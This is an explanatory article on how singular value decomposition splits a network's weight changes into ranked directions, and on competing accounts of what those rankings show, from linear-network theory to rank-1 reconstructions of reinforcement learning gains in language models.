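# Splitting a network's weight changes into directions and comparing how strongly each grows

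## How weight changes are split into directions and ranked

A neural network computes its outputs using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the task. In a model with 100 million weights, these changes trace a path through a space of 100 million dimensions, which nobody can inspect directly. Researchers can save the weights at intervals and compute how they changed. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, then rewrites the changes as movement along a short list of directions, ordered by how much of the movement each one accounts for.

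In many published runs, a few of the millions of available directions account for most of the weights' movement. Some researchers take the strongest directions as a record of what the network learns and when. Others object that almost any long path would look about as concentrated, or that the concentration comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns the slope of the error into a step. The dispute is partly about evidence, but it also arises because people decompose different things and give the results the same name.

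### Weights, gradients and updates

Most of a network's weights are in matrices. A layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, applies a simple nonlinear function φ, and passes the result to the next layer. W has a row for each output of the layer and a column for each input, so each entry sets how strongly one input affects one output. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example, the multilayer perceptron, which chains L such layers: f(x) = W_L φ(W_{L−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x))).

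Training lowers the loss, a number that grows as the outputs on the training examples move away from their targets. The gradient is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and the simplest training method takes a small step the opposite way. Common optimizers modify this step. AdamW, which is often used for language models, averages recent gradients and rescales the step separately for each weight. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, writes the change at step t as δ_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t = −η_t · O(gradient, state), where θ is the list of all the weights, η_t is the learning rate, and O is whatever the optimizer does to the gradient, given its state, the information it keeps from earlier steps. Weight changes therefore depend on the optimizer as well as on the data and the loss.

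An update is the change in the weights over one training step, or between two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). A displacement, written ΔW for the matrix of one layer, is the total change since the start of the training under study. For a fine-tuned language model, the starting point is the model before fine-tuning. The displacement is the sum of all the updates so far, so even large updates can cancel and leave no displacement.

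### Strength and energy share

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ1 u1 v1ᵀ + σ2 u2 v2ᵀ + σ3 u3 v3ᵀ + …

Each product u vᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. All its rows are multiples of one another, meaning the matrix has rank one. The u's have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same is true of the v's. The numbers σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, or strengths. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) describes the whole expression as a sum of patterns. The rank of M is the number of patterns with nonzero strength.

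The squared strengths add up to the sum of the squared entries of M, a total that researchers often call energy. A direction's energy share is its squared strength divided by that total. Squaring exaggerates differences, so if M has only two directions, with strengths of 3 and 1, their shares are 90% and 10%.

Balzano and colleagues state the classical theorem, usually credited to Eckart and Young, that among all matrices of rank r, the sum of the first r pieces is closest to M, with a squared error equal to the sum of the squared strengths left out. If the leading piece has an energy share of 80%, the best rank-one approximation of M misses 20% of the squared movement. The theorem concerns only squared size, not the network's loss or accuracy, and a direction with a 1% share may matter a great deal to either.

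Some researchers summarize the strengths with a single number, such as the stable rank, which is the total energy divided by σ1², or one over the leading energy share. It equals 1 when a single pattern holds all the energy, and it rises roughly with the number of patterns that share the energy. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* computes the stable rank of the weight matrices W rather than of ΔW, so its values also reflect the network's initial weights.

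### Two calculations with the name "rank-1"

A matrix decomposition is an SVD of one layer's displacement at one moment. The rows of the matrix ΔW correspond to the layer's outputs and the columns to its inputs, so u1 is a pattern over the outputs and v1 is a pattern over the inputs. The leading piece adds u1 to the output in proportion to how much of v1 is present in the input. For a layer with m outputs and n inputs, m + n + 1 numbers are enough to describe this piece.

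Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that a rank-1 update recovers nearly all of a model's gain from reinforcement learning. To make this update, they take σ1 u1 v1ᵀ from each ΔW, scale it up to the size of the whole ΔW, and add it to the original model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same method and specifies the Frobenius norm, the square root of the energy, as the measure of size. The scaling factor is therefore one over the square root of the leading energy share, so a piece with a 4% share is multiplied by five. The resulting model has moved much further along its leading pattern than the trained model did.

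A trajectory decomposition is an SVD of many changes at once. The researcher writes each update or displacement as one long row of numbers, with a column for each weight, then stacks the rows in order of time and decomposes the stack. Each v is a direction in weight space that all the moments share, and the corresponding u and σ give its coefficient at each moment, which is how far the weights moved along that direction. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in this sense when they extend a reinforcement learning run along a straight line. They note that the method of Cai and colleagues, which runs a separate SVD at every checkpoint, gives a new pair of patterns each time, and these can rotate as training proceeds, whereas a trajectory decomposition gives one fixed direction for the whole period.

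A shared trajectory direction also takes far more numbers to describe than a leading matrix piece. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the direction takes 16.8 million numbers, while the matrix piece takes 8,193. When reshaped into a matrix, the direction can have any rank.

Decomposing a layer's trajectory and decomposing a single displacement matrix can give very different results. As an artificial example, suppose that a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has displacement ΔW(t) = t·I at time t, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every displacement is a multiple of I, so the trajectory has rank one and its leading direction holds 100% of the energy. But the strengths of I are all equal, so decomposing a single displacement matrix gives 1,000 pieces with a share of 0.1% each.

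Now suppose that every update is a single outer product u vᵀ, with new vectors each time, perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A matrix decomposition of any one update finds a single piece with all the energy. The updates are perpendicular to each other as long rows, however, so a trajectory decomposition of 100 such updates of equal size finds 100 directions with 1% each. (The displacement after 100 of these updates has rank 100 as well, so even within matrix decomposition it matters whether one takes an update or a displacement.)

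Something close to the identity-matrix case occurs in real training. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97 at once. The models had between 0.3 and 2.2 million weights and were trained until grokking, the sudden rise in test accuracy that can come long after training accuracy is high. Rebuilding the final models from only two to six trajectory directions restored 95% of the full model's accuracy in all 15 combinations of model size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Matrix decompositions did far worse. When Xu kept only the 64 strongest pieces of each layer's ΔW, accuracy was between 3% and 87%, even though 64 pieces hold about 90% of the energy in the smaller models, whose layers are 128 wide.

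The experiment shows that a path can be nearly one-dimensional while every matrix along it is close to full rank. It does not show that the trained network is simple. Each trajectory direction contains one number for every weight it covers, and Xu took the directions from checkpoints of the same run, some of them close to the final weights, so the method had an advantage over the matrix decompositions.

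Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, calls the two kinds of concentration "related but distinct objects" and found a milder mismatch between them. In small transformers trained on copying, pattern completion and random labels, the effective number of trajectory directions that carried the change in outputs was 3.8, 11.0 and 13.0 respectively. A matrix decomposition of the output layer's displacement showed a similar spread of strengths in all three. Large models need not have concentrated matrices. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a matrix decomposition of the difference between two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, in which the ten strongest pieces of each layer's difference held only 10 to 19% of the energy.

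### Computing a trajectory decomposition

The procedure needs only saved weights. Wei and colleagues run it on each weight matrix separately, while Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applies the same steps to all the weights together.

1. Save checkpoints θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_T during training.
2. Subtract. Neighbouring checkpoints give updates, θ_{t+1} − θ_t; the starting point gives displacements, θ_t − θ_0.
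3. Flatten each difference into a single row of p numbers, where p is the number of weights.
4. Stack the T rows into a matrix X, with T rows and p columns.
5. Compute the inner product of every pair of rows. These fill a T-by-T table, the Gram matrix G = XXᵀ.
6. Find the eigenvalues λ_k and eigenvectors u_k of G, that is, the directions that G only stretches and the amounts by which it stretches them. The strengths are σ_k = √λ_k.
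7. Recover each direction in weight space as v_k = Xᵀu_k / σ_k, and its coefficient at time t as the inner product of row t with v_k, which equals σ_k times the t-th entry of u_k.

The Gram matrix XXᵀ makes this computation practical. Finding the directions directly would require working with XᵀX, which has a row and a column for every weight. For the version of GPT-2 that Xu studied, with 124 million weights, XᵀX would have about 1.5 × 10^16 entries and fill some 60 million gigabytes. With ten updates, the Gram matrix has 100 entries. It gives the same directions because if XXᵀu = λu, then multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu), so Xᵀu is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) used the same identity to analyse random paths mathematically in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*.

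Each entry of G is the inner product of two updates. It is large and positive when they point the same way, about zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when one undoes the other. A strong leading direction means that many updates point the same way.

The method still requires storing T full copies of the weights and computing their inner products, which takes time proportional to T² times p. Xu computes the whole table of inner products once, then takes a smaller table from it for each window, a set of consecutive updates that are decomposed together. For models too large even for that, Xu multiplies each update by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few hundred numbers while roughly preserving distances. With windows of ten updates and 100 numbers per update, the ratio between neighbouring strengths in a small language model was off by 7.4% on average and by 20.2% at worst; with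 1,000 numbers, the average error fell to 2.5%. This is accurate enough to detect a ratio of 1.7 but rather poor for a ratio of 1.1. The strengths and coefficients can still be estimated from the shrunken updates, but the directions can't be put back into the model because they are made of random mixtures of weights.

In Honarvar's notation, the squared strength of a direction is the sum of its squared coefficients over time, σ_k² = Σ_t a_{k,t}². The strength therefore doesn't show when the weights moved. A direction has a strength of 10 if the weights move along it by 1 in each of 100 updates, or by 10 in a single update and not at all in the others. Coefficients that alternate between +1 and −1 for 100 updates also give a strength of 10, although the weights end where they began. The coefficients show when a direction grows, but their overall sign is arbitrary because v and −v describe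 the same line. When two strengths are equal, the individual directions are also arbitrary, and only the plane they span is fixed.

### A run with two known directions

An example shows how the ranking works on directions that are known in advance. Four updates move the weights along two perpendicular directions of length one, a and b, by (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), where the first number is the movement along a and the second is the movement along b. The directions could represent two skills, with learning of the first slowing down while learning of the second speeds up.

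The inner products of the updates give this Gram matrix:

| | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Update 2 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Update 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Update 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

Its eigenvalues are about 34.8, 9.2, 0 and 0. The strengths are the square roots of the nonzero eigenvalues, about 5.90 and 3.03, and the energy shares are 79% and 21%. So far the method has found the correct number of directions, two.

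The directions the decomposition returns, however, are mixtures of a and b. The leading one is about 0.90a + 0.43b, with coefficients 3.6, 3.1, 2.7 and 2.2. The other is about −0.43a + 0.90b, with coefficients −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.3. Movement along a fell from 4 to 1 while movement along b rose from 0 to 3, but a plot of only the leading coefficient would show a single process slowing by about 40%.

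The leading direction is the mixture because it is defined as the direction with the largest sum of squared coefficients. That sum is 30 along a, 14 along b and 34.8 along the mixture, which includes some movement from both. The SVD would have returned a and b only if their coefficients had also been perpendicular over time, meaning that the products of the paired numbers summed to zero. Here the products are 0, 3, 4 and 3, which sum to 10. When a network learns two skills during overlapping periods, this sum will generally be nonzero, and the SVD will blend the skills.

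### Choices that change the ranking

The same four updates give quite different answers under other conventions, all of which researchers use in some form.

| Rows in the stack | Leading energy share | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|
| Four updates | 79% | 0.90a + 0.43b |
| Four updates, average subtracted | 100% | 0.71a − 0.71b |
| Four displacements from the start | 97% | 0.93a + 0.37b |
| Four displacements from the end | 96% | 0.77a + 0.64b |
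| First two updates only | 98% | 0.99a + 0.12b |
| Last two updates only | 95% | 0.50a + 0.86b |

Updates and displacements span the same directions, since adding updates gives displacements and subtracting successive displacements gives updates. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) makes a similar observation that the positions and movements of the weights lie in similar spaces that differ only by a shift. But the directions rank differently. The first update is part of all four displacements and the last is part of only one, so early movement is counted repeatedly. This raises the leading direction's share from 79% for updates to 97% for displacements, even though the run is the same. The result also depends on the reference point. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), an early use of the method for drawing training paths, measured displacements from the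 final weights, which in the example shifts the leading direction towards b.

Subtracting the average row before the SVD turns the calculation into ordinary principal component analysis (PCA). In the example, this removes the average update, (2.5, 1.5), and leaves the exchange of a for b, a single direction with all the energy. Centred results describe how the rows vary around their mean, while uncentred results describe where the weights went. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein centre their paths. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, deliberately does not, arguing that displacements from the start have no reason to average to zero and that centring removes the steady drift under study. Both choices are defensible, but a share of energy calculated with centring can't be compared with one calculated without it.

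The period covered can change the result as much as anything in the network. Xu saved the weights of a 51-million-parameter transformer every 200 steps for 10,000 steps. The leading direction held 60% of the energy in displacements over the first 4,000 steps, and 81% over the remaining 6,000, measured from step 4,000. These two leading directions were 71 degrees apart, partly because the training objective changed at step 4,000. A single decomposition of the whole run gives one leading direction and one share (79% for unadjusted displacements), which doesn't show that the direction changed. Shorter windows reveal such changes, and some researchers slide a window along the run to look for stages of training. But short windows also bias the leading share upward, because a stack of ten rows has at most ten directions, so its leading share cannot fall below 10%. Matrix decompositions also depend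 on the period. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) cites earlier work in which weight changes came especially close to low rank over stretches of 1,000 to 2,000 steps.

Studies also differ in which weights they include and how they scale them. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) stacks updates of only the attention weights, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text, while Wei and colleagues obtain a separate direction for every weight matrix. In a joint stack, layers with many weights or large movements dominate. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore reports shares twice, once for raw displacements and once after dividing each layer's displacement by that layer's size in the starting model. Longer rows also count more, and late displacements tend to be the longest. When Xu rescaled every displacement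 to the same length, the leading share over the full run dropped from 79% to 71%.

A direction's energy share should be its energy divided by the energy of all the directions, but people who compute only the first few sometimes divide by the energy of those few. For one matrix in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Wei and colleagues report that the leading direction accounts for 81.4% of the variance within the five strongest directions. Its share of the total energy must be lower, by an amount that depends on how much energy the remaining directions hold.

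## The view that the data decides which directions grow first

A ranking of directions by strength would be most informative if each strength depended on something identifiable in the training data. This is true in one simple class of networks, those with no nonlinear function between their layers. The data fixes a set of directions in advance, and each one grows along a curve that can be calculated from how strongly the data supports it. This result is the theoretical basis for reading the strongest directions as a record of learning. Researchers disagree about how much of it applies to the networks people use in practice.

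### Why gradients are sums of simple patterns

Suppose that a layer computes z = Wx. A small change in the weight that links input j to output i changes the loss in proportion to x_j times δ_i, where δ_i is the sensitivity of the loss to output i. For one training example, the gradient of the whole matrix is therefore δxᵀ, an outer product with rank one. (In a transformer, every position in the text contributes its own outer product.)

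The gradient for a batch is the sum of these terms. Regularities that many examples share produce strong directions in the gradient because their terms add up. If 100 examples contribute the same pattern with a strength of 1, their sum is a single pattern with a strength of 100. If they instead contribute 100 patterns that are perpendicular in both their inputs and their outputs, the sum has 100 patterns with a strength of 1 each. The outer products don't by themselves concentrate updates in a few directions, since a batch of 500 examples can have a gradient of rank 500.

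### A linear network with one hidden layer

To follow what happens over many steps, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed a network that computes y = W2 W1 x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the two-layer version trains differently because the gradient of each layer contains the weights of the other. They assumed squared error, a small learning rate λ, and whitened inputs, meaning inputs whose features are uncorrelated and equally large. The weights then follow

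τ dW1/dt = W2ᵀ(C − W2W1)

τ dW2/dt = (C − W2W1)W1ᵀ

Here τ = 1/λ, t is time measured in passes through the data, and C is the input-output correlation matrix, the sum of y xᵀ over all examples. These equations depend on the data only through C.

The SVD of C is s1 p1 q1ᵀ + s2 p2 q2ᵀ + …, using p and q for the directions to keep u free. Each term, called a mode, pairs an input pattern q with the output pattern p that tends to accompany it, and s is the strength of the association.

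Now suppose that the starting weights already match these modes. The first layer turns each input pattern q into a hidden pattern of its own, with a weight of a, and the second layer turns that hidden pattern into p, with a weight of b. If the hidden patterns are perpendicular, the modes don't affect one another, and the matrix equations reduce to two numbers per mode:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

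The product u = ab is the strength of the mode in the function that the whole network computes. By the product rule, τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). If the two layers start with equal weights, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2u and

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor s − u is the error that remains, which shrinks to zero as the network fits the mode. The factor u appears because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weight, so a mode that is weak in both layers receives only a weak push. At first u grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and later it levels off at s. The result is an S-curve:

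u(t) = s e^{2st/τ} / (e^{2st/τ} − 1 + s/u0)

where u0 is the starting strength. The mode reaches half its final strength at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u0 − 1). Apart from the logarithm, which changes slowly, this time is inversely proportional to s.

This ordering depends on having two layers. With one layer, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u. Starting from zero, every mode would reach half its final strength at 0.69τ, whatever its s, and the ratio between any two modes' strengths would stay constant.

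As recently as 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* presented the result as one of the solvable cases in which a theory of deep learning can be checked against experiments.

### Two modes with correlation strengths of 4 and 1

Two modes that both start at u0 = 0.01 can be far apart during training if one has s = 4 and the other has s = 1.

| Time | Strength of the s = 4 mode | Strength of the s = 1 mode | Ratio |
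|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.25τ | 0.07 | 0.016 | 4.4 |
| 0.5τ | 0.48 | 0.027 | 18 |
| 0.75τ | 2.01 | 0.043 | 46 |
| 1τ | 3.53 | 0.069 | 51 |
| 1.5τ | 3.99 | 0.17 | 24 |
| 2.3τ | 4.00 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 5τ | 4.00 | 1.00 | 4 |

The stronger mode reaches half its final strength at about 0.75τ, and the weaker one at about 2.30τ. At 0.75τ the stronger mode is about 46 times as strong as the weaker one, but at the end of training it is only 4 times as strong. The ratio peaks at about 54, near 0.9τ, and then falls for the rest of training. The ratio therefore depends on when it is measured, and using its value at 0.75τ as a measure of the data would overestimate the difference between the modes more than tenfold.

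These figures describe the function of the whole network, but a matrix decomposition applies to one layer. Since a and b are equal, each layer's strength is the square root of u, so the ratio within a layer is 6.8 at 0.75τ and 2 at the end. Subtracting the starting weight of 0.1 from each strength gives the layer's displacement, and the ratio then becomes about 12 at 0.75τ and 2.1 at the end. The leading direction's share of the displacement's energy falls from 99% to 82% between those times, even though the network has only added to what it had learned.

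Ranking the modes by their updates gives yet another order. From about 1.2τ onwards, the layer's weights move faster along the weaker mode than along the stronger one, which has almost stopped growing. An SVD of a single late update would therefore rank the weaker mode first, although an SVD of the displacement would rank the stronger mode first throughout the run.

The order also depends on the modes' starting strengths. If the weaker mode began at 0.2 instead of 0.01, it would reach half its final strength at 0.69τ, slightly before the stronger mode. The data determines the order only when the starting strengths are similar, or so small that the differences between them hardly matter.

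### What the calculation assumes

The calculation starts from small weights that already point along the data's directions, the p's and q's. Real training starts from random weights, which first have to turn towards these directions. In simulations with small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation but that learning happened later than it predicted.

Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An Analytic Theory of Generalization Dynamics and Transfer Learning*, examined this alignment lag in networks with 100 inputs and 50 outputs. The lag was short with one hidden layer but much longer with three, where the directions finished aligning only around the time their strengths rose. Stronger modes aligned sooner. Early in training, the leading direction in a deep network may therefore be only partly aligned with the data, and successive matrix decompositions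 will show it rotating.

A theorem in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) explains why the weights align. While the weights of a two-layer linear network are small, their component along each mode grows roughly as e^{st}, in suitable units of time, where s is the mode's strength in the data. The strongest mode therefore soon dominates. If the weights start with a typical size of ε, then by the time the component along the strongest mode has grown to about 1, the rest is about ε^{1 − s2/s1}, where s1 and s2 are the two largest strengths. For ε = 0.01 and strengths of 4 and 1, that is about 0.03. For strengths of 4 and 3, it is about 0.3, and the weights are far from rank one. The modes therefore separate clearly only if the weights start small and the strengths differ enough.

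Fine-tuning doesn't obviously meet either starting condition, because the weights begin large and already trained. The same is true of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a language model for answers that a program can check. The two-mode formula therefore can't be applied directly to the rank-1 results for those models.

Some modes of the data come from noise and aren't worth learning. Lampinen and Ganguli generated their outputs from a known linear rule plus noise, and calculated how the noise changed C. With 100 inputs, 50 outputs and noise of standard size, the noise alone produces strengths of up to about 1.71, and a real association with a strength below 0.84 produces no distinguishable direction in C. As training continues, the network learns progressively weaker modes until it reaches those produced by noise, and test error begins to rise. The data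 still determines the order in which directions grow, but a growing direction can reflect chance patterns in the training sample.

The order in which modes are learned also depends on the optimizer. Computing the gradient from small random batches seems to have little effect on it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that a simulated six-layer linear network still learned in stages, though each mode took longer. But *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that another optimizer can reverse the order. Spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the optimizer Muon, makes the nonzero strengths of each update equal. All modes then grow at the same rate, so the weakest finish first, although the data still sets their final strengths. In the two-mode example, both modes would reach a strength of 1 together, when the weaker would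 be complete and the stronger only a quarter complete.

The squared loss is another simplification, because it makes each mode stop growing at a definite level. The cross-entropy loss used for classifiers and language models can keep the weights growing even after the network gets every training answer right.

### How much survives in nonlinear networks

Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The features came from a branching tree, so closely related items shared more of them. The learning curves resembled those of the linear network, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this similarity was "likely to be problem dependent". Lampinen and Ganguli found similar stages with leaky ReLU, a function that shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their nonlinear networks began to overfit earlier, which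 they attributed to noise modes being carried along by strong modes the network had already learned.

A harder test is to predict when a network will learn something it has not yet learned. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) gave a two-layer network five skills to learn. Each skill was to report whether three particular bits out of 32 contained an odd or even number of ones, and some skills came up more often than others. Their model has the same S-curve as the linear network, and how often a skill appears sets its growth rate. After they fitted one constant to a network trained on a single skill, the model predicted when the other skills would emerge. They got a similar result for a transformer.

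In that experiment the second skill appeared about a third as often as the first, and the fifth about a thirteenth as often, so under the model they should take about 3 and 13 times as long to emerge. All five skills end at the same strength, so a ranking made after training would not show the order in which the network learned them. These strengths describe the network's outputs, so Nam and colleagues' prediction doesn't establish that each skill has its own direction in the weights.

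Zhang and colleagues offer a broader account of learning in stages, in which training passes near a series of saddles. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The gradient is small near a saddle, so the loss stays almost flat until the weights have moved far enough away for it to drop quickly. In their account, the network begins to use one or a few more units between one saddle and the next. These units may be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that scan an image) or attention heads (the parallel components of a transformer's attention).

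For linear networks, this agrees with the earlier result. Different strengths in the data lead to separate stages, each of which increases the rank of the weights. When Zhang and colleagues made all the strengths equal, only the first plateau remained, because all the modes grew together.

In other networks, the starting weights determine which unit grows first. Zhang and colleagues analysed networks whose outputs depend on the square of a unit's incoming weights, along with linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention used in transformers. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1/(1/v0 − t). Suppose two units start at 0.010 and 0.008. When the first reaches 1, at t = 99, the second has only reached about 0.038. The first unit started 25% larger and is now 26 times larger, although the data affects both units in the same way.

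This is the most serious theoretical objection to treating relative growth as evidence of structure in the data, because it shows that a small chance difference in initialization can produce a large lead. The data still affects what the leading unit computes. But when Zhang and colleagues equalized the data's strengths in linear self-attention, the plateaus became shorter without disappearing, as one would expect if the starting weights were separating the units. Differences in the starting weights also leave a few units with large weights and the others near zero, whereas differences in the data produce low-rank weights.

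In tanh networks, small weights first become nearly rank one, as in a linear network, because tanh is almost linear near zero. Zhang and colleagues do not expect the later stages to follow in general once the weights are larger. Large random starting weights also usually remove the stages.

*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) found a pattern closer to the linear one in a network that uses ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The network learned to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. The rank of its first-layer weights rose each time it learned another cluster of the data, though the network learned faster than the linear theory predicts.

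In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how many directions a two-layer network with a smooth nonlinear function can use, but not which direction grows first. (The lead author, Alec Xu, is not the Xu whose grokking experiments appeared earlier.) The theorem assumes whitened inputs, squared loss, small starting weights with perpendicular columns, and a fixed second layer. If the network has K outputs, the changes to its first layer take place mostly within a subspace of 2K dimensions, which can be found from the starting weights and the first gradient alone.

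This follows from the outer products. The error in the K outputs passes backwards through the second layer to reach the first, so it arrives in at most K independent patterns. The slope of the nonlinear function then rescales the error separately for each hidden neuron. If the function is smooth and the weights are small, these slopes are nearly equal and the gradient's rank stays at about K. The slope of ReLU jumps between 0 and 1, so different examples switch off different neurons and the gradient spreads over more directions. The subspace has 2K dimensions because it includes the first gradient's K input patterns and another K obtained by carrying that gradient's output patterns back through the starting weights.

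The theorem allows some movement outside the subspace at each step, up to a limit that becomes looser if the gradient's main directions rotate. In experiments, Xu and colleagues found the same concentration in four-layer networks with unwhitened inputs and cross-entropy loss. The concentration was weaker with Adam and Muon than with ordinary gradient descent with momentum.

They also trained a compressed network to classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images with 784 pixels each and ten classes. Its internal layers were only 20 (2K) wide. Its test accuracy closely followed that of the full network when its starting directions came from the predicted subspace, but it got stuck at a noticeably worse solution when they were random. The predicted subspace is therefore useful for learning, as well as being where the weights move.

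Even so, the limit of 2K comes from the number of outputs, not from how simple the data is. A ten-class problem could have complicated inputs and still produce low-rank changes. The theorem also requires fewer than half as many outputs as inputs, and a typical language model does not meet this condition. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 possible tokens, while the layers in its smallest version are 768 numbers wide.

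### Weights and displacements can show opposite trends

In the linear theory, the starting weights are close to zero, so the weights and their displacement are nearly the same matrix. In ordinary training the two matrices differ, because the starting weights are random numbers of appreciable size, with their strength spread over many directions. This difference explains why two well-known findings about rank appear to contradict each other.

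*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) studies how weights change from their starting values. Its theorem covers a simplified transformer that trains only its attention weights, which are diagonal matrices with very small starting values. In this setting, training proceeds in stages, and each stage adds at most one to the rank of the products that determine the attention. The experiments trained ordinary transformers with Adam on images and text, and tracked the change in W_K W_Qᵀ, the product of two attention matrices that determines how strongly each position attends to every other. The stable rank of this change rose gradually but stayed low compared with the spread of the starting weights, and the stages were clearer when the starting weights were smaller.

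A rising stable rank means the leading energy share is falling. The two-mode calculation gives roughly this pattern after its peak, as other directions join the one that led early on. But the experiments did not use the data's modes to predict which direction would grow first, so they support learning by gradual addition more directly than they support the claim that the data sets the order.

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks*, studied the weights themselves and found the opposite trend. Large singular values grew much faster than small ones, and the weight matrices became more concentrated over time. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports the full experiments on image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling, with further evidence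 from language models of up to 3 billion weights. Yunis measures concentration with the effective rank, which is the entropy of the singular values after dividing them by their sum. The effective rank falls as fewer directions hold more of the total, and it fell in nearly every matrix.

Both findings can be true of the same run. If a few directions grow on top of a broad random start, the weights become more concentrated. The displacement leaves out the random start, so it can begin with one dominant direction and become less concentrated as more directions grow. An earlier version of *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* similarly notes that trained weights need not be low-rank even when their difference from the starting weights is.

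Weight decay can widen this gap. Yunis found that stronger weight decay made the weights more concentrated, until too much made them collapse. The weights become concentrated partly because weight decay erases random starting weights that the gradient doesn't maintain. But erasing them also changes the weights in many directions, so a network can end with low-rank weights and a high-rank displacement. This may partly explain why the displacement matrices in the grokking experiments described earlier were so hard to compress.

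Yunis's measurements also conflict with an assumption of the linear theory. For modes to grow independently in a deep linear network, the output directions of each layer must match the input directions of the next. Yunis compared these directions in neighbouring layers and found only weak alignment, which appeared among the strongest directions soon after training began and then became more diffuse. Large singular values still grew faster. The pattern therefore occurs even where the proof's assumption fails, but it must arise in some other way, and the formula for two modes may not give the right growth rates.

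Faster growth of the largest singular values also doesn't show that the data determined which ones grew fastest, because an early lead caused by the starting weights can reinforce itself, as in the example with two units. Yunis provides more relevant evidence by training networks on the same inputs with either correct or random labels. The middle layers had a lower effective rank with correct labels than with random ones. In the simplest network, neighbouring layers also stayed aligned when the labels were correct, but aligned and then lost their alignment when the labels were random.

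The architecture and inputs were the same, so the difference must come from the labels, either directly or through their effect on the course of training. Linear theory suggests a direct effect, since Lampinen and Ganguli calculated that randomizing the outputs spreads the data's strength over many weak modes, which the network learns more slowly. But some of the difference in rank may reflect how far each network had got in fitting its data, because the networks with random labels fitted them only late in training, and the speech model never fitted them perfectly.

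## The view that one direction carries the gains of reinforcement learning

Because RLVR starts from large, trained weights, the theory of growing modes doesn't predict how many directions it will use. Two groups, Cai and colleagues and Wei and colleagues, measured this and concluded that one direction per weight matrix reproduces nearly all of the reasoning ability that RLVR adds. But Cai and colleagues used a matrix decomposition and Wei and colleagues a trajectory decomposition, so evidence for one claim doesn't automatically support the other.

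In RLVR, the model writes several answers to each question, a program marks them right or wrong, and the optimizer changes the weights to make answers like the right ones more probable. Most of these experiments use GRPO, DAPO or RLOO, which differ mainly in how they score the answers against one another and how much they let the model change in one step.

### Rebuilding a model from one piece per layer

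Cai and colleagues built rank-1 models from the enlarged leading piece of each layer's ΔW. Across models with 7 to 32 billion weights, these averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning benchmarks. Rank-1 versions did slightly worse than the original checkpoints early in training and matched them later. The result extended beyond mathematics. A 4-billion-weight model trained on Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, won 65% of its games against one of Google's Gemini models, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

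The 99.17% figure is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the improvement, so a base model can score well on it before any reinforcement learning. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 73.9% to 88.5% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The base model alone would therefore score 84% on Cai and colleagues' measure. A model with 99.17% of the final accuracy would have kept about 95% of the gain, which is still remarkable for one piece per matrix.

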